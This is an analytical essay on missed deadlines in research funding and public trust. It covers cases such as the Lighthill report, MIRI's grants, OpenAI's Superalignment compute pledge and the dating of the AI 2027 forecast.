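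It is hard to say whether this persistence was wise. Some specialists complained that confidence in fuel cells was drawing resources away from other efficient ways of producing heat and power together. Japanese companies began selling home fuel cells in 2009 and, with large subsidies, eventually installed hundreds of thousands. The technology worked, but much later than newspapers had predicted in 2001 and mostly outside Germany.

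### The Lighthill report and the AI cuts

AI researchers in the 1950s made bold forecasts with specific deadlines. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Computers have since done both, but a machine did not beat the world chess champion until 1997, thirty years after his deadline.

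Machine translation was the first area to lose its funding. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, thought machine translation in important fields might be a reality within three to five years. American agencies spent around $20 million on the problem over the next decade. In 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of the funding ended.

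#### What Lighthill argued

In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council, the country's main public funder of academic AI research, asked Sir James Lighthill to assess the field. Lighthill was a distinguished Cambridge mathematician who specialized in fluid dynamics and had never worked on AI. The council published his report in 1973, with replies from researchers.

He divided the field into three parts. The first was automation for practical purposes, such as reading printed characters, and the second used computers to study the brain. He thought both were worthwhile, though disappointing so far. The third, which included building general-purpose robots, was supposed to connect the other two, and he believed it had failed to do so. He reported that most people in and around the field admitted to "a pronounced feeling of disappointment" with the results of the previous 25 years.

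Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion. If a robot can choose among ten actions at every step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans, which a computer of the time could search, but 10 billion ten-step plans. A program that solved a small puzzle could therefore be useless in an ordinary room. This made success in the laboratory a poor guide to how close researchers were to a practical machine, though many of the field's early forecasts had relied on it.

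John McCarthy, the American who named artificial intelligence, and two British researchers debated Lighthill on television that summer. McCarthy argued that AI was a subject in its own right, the study of how any system could solve problems, and did not need to justify itself as a bridge between automation and brain science. He had a point, since Lighthill's three categories left out what most AI researchers thought they were studying, but his argument did not answer the complaint about what they had promised.

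The council then concentrated its support on a few universities, and Edinburgh, which had the country's largest group, lost much of the money for its robotics work. Generous public funding returned only in 1983, when the British government started the Alvey programme, a £350 million effort in advanced computing that included AI. Ministers acted largely because Japan had announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers.

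#### Were missed promises the cause?

Historians disagree about what happens to funding when expectations fall. Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI gives the traditional account, in which researchers promised too much and their backers lost patience. The roboticist Hans Moravec told Crevier that American researchers fell short of what they had promised DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, but felt unable to promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. Moravec also recalled DARPA officials talking about cutting contracts to teach researchers a lesson.

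In a 2020 article, the British historian of science Jon Agar put more weight on Lighthill himself. Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he was unlikely to admire robots that stacked blocks, whatever their builders had said. Agar also found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the beginning. On this account, the missed promises gave officials a good argument for what some of them already wanted.

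In 2023, Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argued that there was no "first AI winter", the name people now give to the cuts of the 1970s. He pointed out that the American research community kept growing through the decade. His evidence is mainly American, so it doesn't cast doubt on the British cuts, but it shows that reduced grants at a few famous laboratories don't necessarily mean that a whole field is shrinking.

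In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research that was not directly related to a military purpose. This affected every subject the department funded, including those whose researchers had made no extravagant promises. AI was especially vulnerable because so much of its funding came from DARPA.

A DARPA speech programme suggests that the traditional account is incomplete. In 1971 the agency set a five-year goal of a system that could understand continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an error rate below 10%. Harpy, built at Carnegie Mellon University, met the goal in 1976 with 1,011 words and an error rate of about 5%. DARPA still declined to pay for a follow-up programme, because the goal did not measure what the agency wanted. Harpy could handle only sentences from a very restricted grammar, so it was far from anything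 a pilot or an officer could use.

Missed promises probably contributed to the cuts, since both Lighthill and the DARPA officials complained about them. But they would likely have done less damage if the money had not depended on a couple of agencies whose priorities were already changing.

### What a missed date should tell a funder

These funders had to decide whether a late programme was worth continuing. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a missed date should change a funder's mind. Call a programme sound if it will eventually succeed with continued funding, and unsound if it won't. The rule is:

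odds after the miss = odds before × (chance of a miss if sound ÷ chance of a miss if unsound)

Suppose a funder initially thinks a programme is as likely to be sound as unsound, so the odds that it is sound are 1. Suppose also that 80% of sound programmes miss their first deadline, because nearly everyone is too optimistic, and that 95% of unsound ones do. (The other 5% meet the deadline by lowering the standard.) After a miss, the odds are 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, which is a probability of 46%. The funder has learned almost nothing, because sound and unsound programmes miss about equally often.

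The funder can learn more by checking whether the programme received what it needed and whether it passed its interim milestones. The figures in the table are invented but plausible, and all start from a 50% chance that the programme is sound.

| What the funder observes | Chance of this if sound | Chance of this if unsound | Chance that the programme is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed date, nothing else known | 80% | 95% | 46% |
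| Missed date with half the promised money | 95% | 98% | 49% |
| Missed date with full funding | 40% | 95% | 30% |
| Missed date with full funding, interim milestones also missed | 16% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Missed date with full funding, interim milestones passed | 24% | 9.5% | 72% |

The last two rows assume that, among fully funded programmes that miss the final date, 40% of the sound ones and 90% of the unsound ones had also missed their interim milestones. If a team passed its milestones but missed the final date, the estimated chance that its programme is sound is 72%, higher than at the start. This estimate depends on the milestones measuring progress towards the result. If teams could pass them without getting any closer, sound and unsound programmes would pass equally often and the estimate would stay at 30%.

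The National Ignition Facility fits roughly in the fourth row. A funder using these figures in 2012 would have put its chances of success at about 16%, and it achieved ignition ten years later. This one success doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, since an event with a 16% chance happens about one time in six.

If superalignment is still unsolved in July 2027, the second row will be a better guide than the third, because the team closed early and reportedly never got the computing power it was promised. Missing the deadline would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the original research plan was sound.

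#### When a low chance is still worth paying for

A funder also has to consider what success would be worth. If another £10 million would finish a sound programme whose result is worth £40 million, the funder should continue as long as the programme has more than a 25% chance of being sound. It would pay for the programme at 30% and drop the one at 16%. If the result is worth £200 million, the threshold falls to 5%, and the funder would keep both.

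This common argument for high-risk research is sensible, but it can be abused. If somebody claims a large enough benefit, hardly any run of failures will bring the chance of success below the threshold. A funder can guard against this by comparing programmes. At a 16% chance, the £200 million result is worth £32 million on average, well above the £10 million spent, but a team offering the same result at a 30% chance for the same money would be a better choice.

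### Public agencies, investors and philanthropies

Public agencies tend to respond through formal reviews and annual budgets, so they are often slow to start or stop funding a field. In 1995, the NIH's panel wanted gene therapy money spent differently, not withdrawn. Agencies also react to events unrelated to the research. American fusion budgets, for example, fell partly because oil was cheap. A field that depends on one agency can lose funding after a single review, as British AI research did. German fuel-cell developers, by contrast, could apply to the federal government, their own state or the European Union.

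When expectations fall, private investors leave faster than public funders. Bakker and Budde, in *The Potential and Risks of Technological Hypes*, report that after about ten years of hype about hydrogen, money for research and development became hard to find, private money in particular. People in the field felt they were suffering the consequences of their own earlier overpromising. *Technological hype and disappointment* (2012) concludes that the disappointment mostly hurt areas where high expectations had not led to stable institutions and long-term commitments.

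That fits the German programmes well. But institutions may also form around the more promising projects, and would then get some of the credit for technologies that would have lasted without them.

A delay can ruin an investment even if it barely changes the chance that the science is sound. Suppose £10 million grows to £30 million. If this takes five years, the investor earns about 25% a year, but if it takes ten, the return is under 12% a year, which might not justify the risk. Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan calculated in 2016 that American venture capital firms had put about $25 billion into clean energy start-ups between 2006 and 2011 and lost more than half of it. Most of the venture capital firms then left the sector, although solar power and batteries later became enormous industries.

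Philanthropies don't answer to voters or shareholders, so they can support work that others consider too uncertain or too slow. For the same reason, they can also keep funding poor work for longer.

#### Open Philanthropy and MIRI

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, distributes money that comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2016 it published an unusually frank assessment of MIRI.

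MIRI chose five recent results from its theoretical work on how a reliable reasoning system should behave. Open Philanthropy asked its advisers and a group of academics to judge most of them. With one clear exception, the reviewers found the papers competent but not very impressive. The advisers also doubted that this kind of theory would help much if deep learning produced advanced AI within twenty years, a scenario that now looks well worth having considered.

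Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, a third of what MIRI would have needed each year to expand as fast as it wanted. Its reasoning resembled the calculation above. It was unsure of its verdict because few people were qualified to judge the research, and it thought the work could be very valuable if the verdict was wrong. It also wanted to recognize MIRI for drawing attention to alignment before almost anyone else. But it warned that it would probably stop the funding within a few years unless the case for the research improved.

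The grants grew instead. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $3.75 million over three years. It said a machine learning researcher it respected had been very impressed by one of the five results, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It also planned to spend more on AI safety in general. In April 2020 it announced about $7.7 million over two years, part of it from another donor. That was nearly eight times as much per year as in 2016.

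Eight months later, MIRI admitted that its main project had largely failed. The timing suggests that a critical review has little lasting effect on funding if the funder's interest in the whole field is growing quickly. Even the favourable evidence of 2017 concerned a result that MIRI had already shown Open Philanthropy before the first grant, not progress on the newer project. The timing does not prove that the grants were a mistake, because Open Philanthropy had no missed deadline to react to and had also valued MIRI for things other than its papers.

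#### What alignment funders say about dates

Since 2024, alignment funders have said very little in public about goals with deadlines, or about what they would do if a deadline were missed. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. It described the problems in detail but set no date for solving them. The Alignment Project, a fund started by Britain's AI Security Institute, is also organized around research questions.

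ARIA is the main exception, but it dropped milestones because AI had improved quickly, so we can infer little from this about how it would treat a team that was simply late.

There is a reasonable case for avoiding dates, because nobody knows how long alignment will take. Most grants also last only a year or two, so a funder can judge each team when it asks for more money. But a team that doesn't know what will count at renewal has an incentive to make its results sound as impressive as possible. Funders could reduce that incentive by stating in each grant which conditions they will meet and which interim results would lead them to renew or stop funding.

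## Does a missed promise cost public trust?

Writers on hype often say that it reduces public trust in science. Researchers have tested only parts of this claim. People trust a speaker less after he turns out to be wrong, especially if he sounded certain. There is much less evidence that unmet promises damage trust in science as a whole, and a large experiment on news stories about scientific failures found no effect on support for research funding.

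### A claim with little evidence behind it

Some argue that hype raises expectations that science then fails to meet, and that people who feel misled stop believing scientists. Intemann calls this a central concern about hype and cites five works that raise it. She adds that the goals of science communication can conflict. A field needs enthusiasm to attract researchers and money, but it also needs trust, which generating excitement can undermine if the results disappoint.

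Master and Resnik (2013), in *Hype and Public Trust in Science*, examined the claim for biotechnology. They noted that many scholars made it, but that little was known about how hype affects trust, and they called for studies to find out. Other writers now cite them in support of the claim. *Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, does so when it states that hype "spends down public trust". The US government's Office of Research Integrity cites them more cautiously, for a "real risk" that trust will erode further if promises fall short. The claim may well be true, but repetition has not made the evidence any stronger. (Warnings about hype can evidently go beyond the evidence too.)

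The claim is hard to test partly because people can lose trust in different things. Suppose someone read W. French Anderson's 1999 forecast that virtually every disease would have a gene therapy within twenty years. By 2019 she might have stopped trusting the forecast, Anderson, gene therapists or all medical scientists. The forecast was wrong, so she would be right to stop believing it. Losing trust in all medical scientists would be much more serious, and unfair to the many who had made no such promise.

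Long-running surveys show little sign of a general collapse in public trust. In the General Social Survey, roughly four in ten Americans have said in most years since 1973 that they have "a great deal" of confidence in the scientific community. Over that period fusion missed several target dates, gene therapy stalled and the 2015 cancer goal was not met. Achievements could have offset these disappointments, so the survey doesn't prove that hype is harmless, but it makes a large cumulative loss of trust unlikely.

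The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in late 2023, before recovering slightly. Most of the fall was among Republicans, which suggests that political conflict over the pandemic mattered more than unmet promises. *Below the Surface* itself accepts that much of the loss of trust concerns particular topics and comes from political polarization.

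### When scientists turn out to be wrong

Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025), in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, came closer than most to testing the effect of failed predictions. They showed people in Germany ten real statements about COVID-19 by well-known scientists, on subjects such as future waves and how easily the virus spread, and told them after each one whether it had turned out to be correct. One group read a set with eight correct statements, and another read a set by the same scientists with only two.

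| Experiment | Trust after mostly correct statements (1–7) | Trust after mostly incorrect statements (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| June–July 2021 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| January 2022 | 5.9 | 5.0 |

These differences are large for something people read in a few minutes. But on average across all three experiments, with 3,761 people in the two groups, the groups barely differed in whether they intended to keep their distance from others, wash their hands, wear masks or get vaccinated. In the first experiment, people who had read mostly incorrect statements were slightly more willing to be vaccinated than the other group.

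This is surprising because people who trust scientists more are usually much more willing to follow their advice. Wingen and colleagues found the same correlation among people who had read none of the statements. Something else, perhaps a person's general outlook, may influence both trust and behaviour. If so, a short-term fall in trust may not affect what people do, though years of disappointment could have a stronger effect than reading ten statements.

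Two of the experiments included a group that read no statements, but Wingen and colleagues did not report how its trust compared with that of the other two groups. So we can't tell how much of the gap came from errors lowering trust and how much from correct predictions raising it. The scientists in the experiments made forecasts and factual claims but did not promise to deliver anything.

#### The cost of sounding certain

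In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested whether admitting uncertainty protects a speaker whose estimate turns out to be too high. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half heard that it was 60% effective and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. The others heard that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that better data did not yet exist and that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Everyone then learned that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

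The two groups trusted the representative equally at first, so admitting uncertainty had not lowered trust in him. After the bad news, trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had heard the confident version. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, which is fairly small. Willingness to be vaccinated followed the same pattern.

But the cautious announcement was also closer to the truth. The bottom of its range was 10 points above the later figure, while the confident estimate was 20 points above. Some of the benefit may have come from being less wrong rather than from being candid. A fairer test would give both groups the same central estimate, then a result that missed what each group had heard by the same amount.

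In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, Kreps and Kriner report five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty in COVID-19 projections could raise support for science-based policy in the short term. But if scientists later reversed the projections, the gain could shrink, and trust in science could fall. Emphasizing uncertainty also reduced trust in some contexts. A promoter who needs money this year may therefore gain from sounding certain and leave others to deal with any later loss of trust.

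People may also blame the forecaster without giving up on the project. Batteux and colleagues describe an earlier study of investment forecasts that proved wrong. Although people had less trust in forecasters who had not acknowledged uncertainty, they did not withdraw their money. German companies likewise kept developing fuel cells after the early sales dates had passed.

### Does distrust spread from one failure to science as a whole?

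Ophir and Jamieson (2021), in *The effects of media narratives about failures and discoveries in science*, studied how reports of failure affect trust in scientists generally. In early 2019 they randomly assigned 4,497 American adults to read one of five kinds of story:

- a discovery, such as an immunotherapy for leukaemia
- a retraction, in which a scientist had behaved dishonestly
- a claim that science is "in crisis" or "broken"
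- an account of scientists trying to fix such problems
- a story about baseball, for comparison

The stories about problems reduced trust in scientists, and the "crisis" stories had the widest effects. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which Jamieson directs, the paper describes these effects as "adverse, if small". None of the stories changed support for funding science.

The effects also depended on what readers already thought. Among people who trusted scientists, those who saw the problem stories as typical of science were more likely than the rest to believe that science corrects itself, while among people with low trust, they were less likely to believe it. A report of failure may therefore reassure readers who trust scientists and confirm the suspicions of those who don't.

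The stories in these experiments were about retractions and unreliable findings, not missed dates. Readers may judge dishonesty more harshly than optimism. On the other hand, a single story can't reproduce the effect of hearing for decades that fusion is almost ready.

Distrust of an organization can spread to scientists in general, but it seems to weaken as it spreads. The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports an experiment in which some Americans were told of the endorsement. Donald Trump's supporters who learned of it trusted the journal less. They also rated American scientists as less informed and less impartial, but this effect was considerably smaller. The experiment is only a rough guide to how far distrust might spread after a missed promise, which is very different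 from an endorsement.

#### Can admitting a failure restore trust?

Psychologists have had reason to study public trust, since many of their field's published findings failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. *No harm in being self-corrective* reports that researchers who criticize their own work and say they intend to do better appear more trustworthy to the public. But it describes mixed results for trust in psychology as a whole. In one earlier study, explaining the replication crisis or making research more transparent did not change that trust. In another, people trusted the field less after hearing about proposed reforms, possibly because they were surprised that psychologists weren't already working that way.

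An honest admission may therefore help the person who makes it more than it helps the field. That still gives organizations some reason to report their own failures, as MIRI did in 2020.

#### Who does the exaggerating?

Much of the hype that scientists often blame on journalists starts in universities' own press releases. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. The study counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article, for example by applying a result in mice to people.

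| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that did, if the release did | News stories that did, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Treating a correlation as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal or cell studies to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Exaggeration also seems to have brought the universities little extra coverage. At least one news story followed 59% of the press releases with exaggerated advice and 52% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Sumner and colleagues could not know how much coverage a more restrained version of the same release would have received, and they measured exaggeration, not trust. But if exaggeration brings little publicity, universities could avoid the risk to trust without losing much coverage. Their position is more hopeful than that of two teams competing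 for one grant, where a team that shows restraint can lose the money.

### "Almost right" and other defences

How much trust a forecaster deserves after a miss depends partly on how he explains it. Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts and asking them about the results. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts whose forecasts had failed readily accepted that the predicted event had nearly happened. But they tended to reject claims that history had nearly gone differently when those claims threatened their favourite explanations of the past. Both habits were strongest in experts who preferred simple, definite answers.

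In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock measured how far such defences protected people's beliefs. He asked experts in advance how confident they were in their own view of a situation, and how likely an event was if they were right and if their rivals were right. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in her view, and thinks the event has a 90% chance if she is right and a 30% chance if her rivals are. If it doesn't happen, she should lower her confidence to 36% under Bayes' rule. Experts typically lowered their confidence by much less than Bayes' rule implied, given their own estimates.

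A summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, lists the usual excuses as "off on timing, close call, bad luck". Tetlock also recorded experts who said that the conditions for their forecast had not held, or that they had made the right mistake. Any of these can be reasonable:

| Defence | When it is reasonable | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the timing was wrong | The forecaster gives a new date and says what would show that the event will never happen | Livermore achieved ignition, but ten years late |
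| It almost happened | He also admits when his successful forecasts nearly failed | Quebec's separatists lost the 1995 referendum by about one percentage point, so experts who had expected Canada to break up had a point |
| The conditions did not hold | He stated the conditions beforehand | The 1976 fusion planners had done this. Von Eschenbach mentioned growing budgets only after their growth had slowed |
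| It was bad luck | His other forecasts come true about as often as he says they will | A forecaster who gives ten unrelated events an 80% chance should see about eight of them happen |
| It was the right mistake | He explained beforehand why a false alarm would cost less than a missed danger | A city evacuates before a hurricane that then changes course |

The bad-luck defence is the easiest to check if the forecaster has made enough forecasts. If five or fewer of those ten events happened, luck would be a poor excuse, because the chance of that is about 3%. A single miss is very weak evidence against a forecaster. Timing is harder to assess, since someone who keeps moving the date can never be shown to be wrong. A second delay should therefore count against the forecaster more than the first, unless they can point to results achieved in the meantime.

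### Pledges that a company could have kept

These defences are less convincing when the speaker could have kept the pledge, as with OpenAI's pledge of computing power. Kahn reported in May 2024 that the Superalignment team had received far less computing power than promised, and wrote that this called into question whether people should trust the company's other public commitments.

Kahn also drew a parallel with OpenAI's dispute with Scarlett Johansson, then in the news. The actress had refused to lend her voice to ChatGPT, and OpenAI later released a voice that sounded strikingly like hers. The company said the resemblance was a coincidence and that it had paid another actress. The two matters were technically unrelated, but in both, people had to decide whether to take OpenAI's word. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of several safety researchers who had recently left, told Vox that he had "gradually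 lost trust in OpenAI leadership". In the remark Kahn quoted, he was talking about how the company would handle very powerful AI and did not mention the computing pledge.

People can reasonably draw wider conclusions from a broken resource pledge, because it is evidence of what a company will do when a promise becomes expensive to keep, and the same leaders will face similar choices over other promises. The strength of this evidence in OpenAI's case depends on whether it broke its pledge at all, since the company says it is keeping a version that covers all its safety work. Failure to solve a research problem is weaker evidence about honesty, because an honest team can fail even with all the resources it asked for.

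Anthropic has faced similar criticism over a different kind of commitment. In 2023 it committed to pausing development of more powerful models if its safety measures did not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if competitors carried on. In November 2026 a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organizers cited the dropped commitment, and that the statement accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it.

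Anthropic changed its policy openly, which is better than quietly ignoring it, and its argument about competitors may be correct. But competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and a promise to pause is most valuable when rivals are pressing ahead. If a company can withdraw such a promise once it becomes hard to keep, outsiders should give less weight to the next one.

The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably had different reasons for signing. They already followed AI closely, so their reaction is good evidence that a dropped commitment can damage a company's standing among specialists, but it doesn't show whether the wider public noticed.

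### Changing the date of AI 2027

Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and far surpass people by the end of the year. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone. The story reached a very large audience for a forecast, including the American vice president, JD Vance, who said he had read it.

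The scenario was a forecast, since its writers were not promising to build anything and hoped much of it would not happen. Even at publication, Kokotajlo thought it about as likely as not that AI would match people at almost all mental work by 2028, and some of his co-authors expected it to take longer. In November 2025 he said his estimate had moved to around 2030. The next month, the group published a new model that also gave later dates.

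Many people treated the later timeline for the forecast "AI 2027" as a failed prediction. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, suggested that the forecast needed a new name if its authors now expected 2030. They replied that news reports had misunderstood them, because they had considered 2027 the most likely single year for the event but had not thought it more likely than not to happen by then.

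The most likely year for an event can differ from the median estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 45% to some later time or never. The most likely single year is 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2029. The authors had also explained their longer estimates when they published the scenario, so they didn't invent this excuse afterwards. Krishnan still had a point, because far more people saw the title than read the notes on probability. By Intemann's standard, communicators are responsible for the conclusions their intended audience is likely to draw.

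Criticizing forecasters simply for changing their estimates would be a mistake, however. Tetlock's experts went wrong by changing their minds too little. If people punish every public revision, forecasters will keep their old dates or stop giving any. It is also too early to say who was right about *AI 2027*. The year in its title has not begun, and AI already writes most of the code at some leading companies.

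### Can a warning be an advertisement?

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, argued in a 2021 essay that critics often help to promote the technologies they attack, which he called "criti-hype". These critics accept a company's most extravagant claims about how powerful its technology is, but conclude that the effects will be terrible rather than wonderful. For example, people who warn that social media companies can control users' behaviour are repeating what those companies tell advertisers. Everyday problems with the technology then get less attention.

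Vinsel added that critics can benefit from this, since a world-changing technology brings grants and audiences to the people who study its dangers. Intemann cites others who similarly accuse ethicists of exaggerating both the promise and the perils of new technologies.

The argument fits AI companies fairly well. When a company warns that its next product might escape human control, it is also telling investors that the product will be extremely capable. OpenAI used such a danger to recruit researchers in a 2023 announcement. Warnings can also encourage governments to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

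But a warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true. A company that sells flood defences benefits from telling a town that its river is dangerous. If the company would say so about any river, the town learns nothing from the warning and should measure the water level itself rather than conclude that the river is safe. Vinsel's argument is likewise a good reason to discount what AI companies say about their own products, but not to believe the opposite.

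Newton (2026) takes much the same view in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calling the leading AI companies "lousy messengers" on safety but saying it would be foolish to ignore them. Outsiders can give more weight to a warning if it comes with evidence they can check, or if acting on it would hurt the speaker's own interests, as acting on Jakub Pachocki's call for restraint would hurt OpenAI's. A warning that only rivals should slow down would deserve more suspicion.
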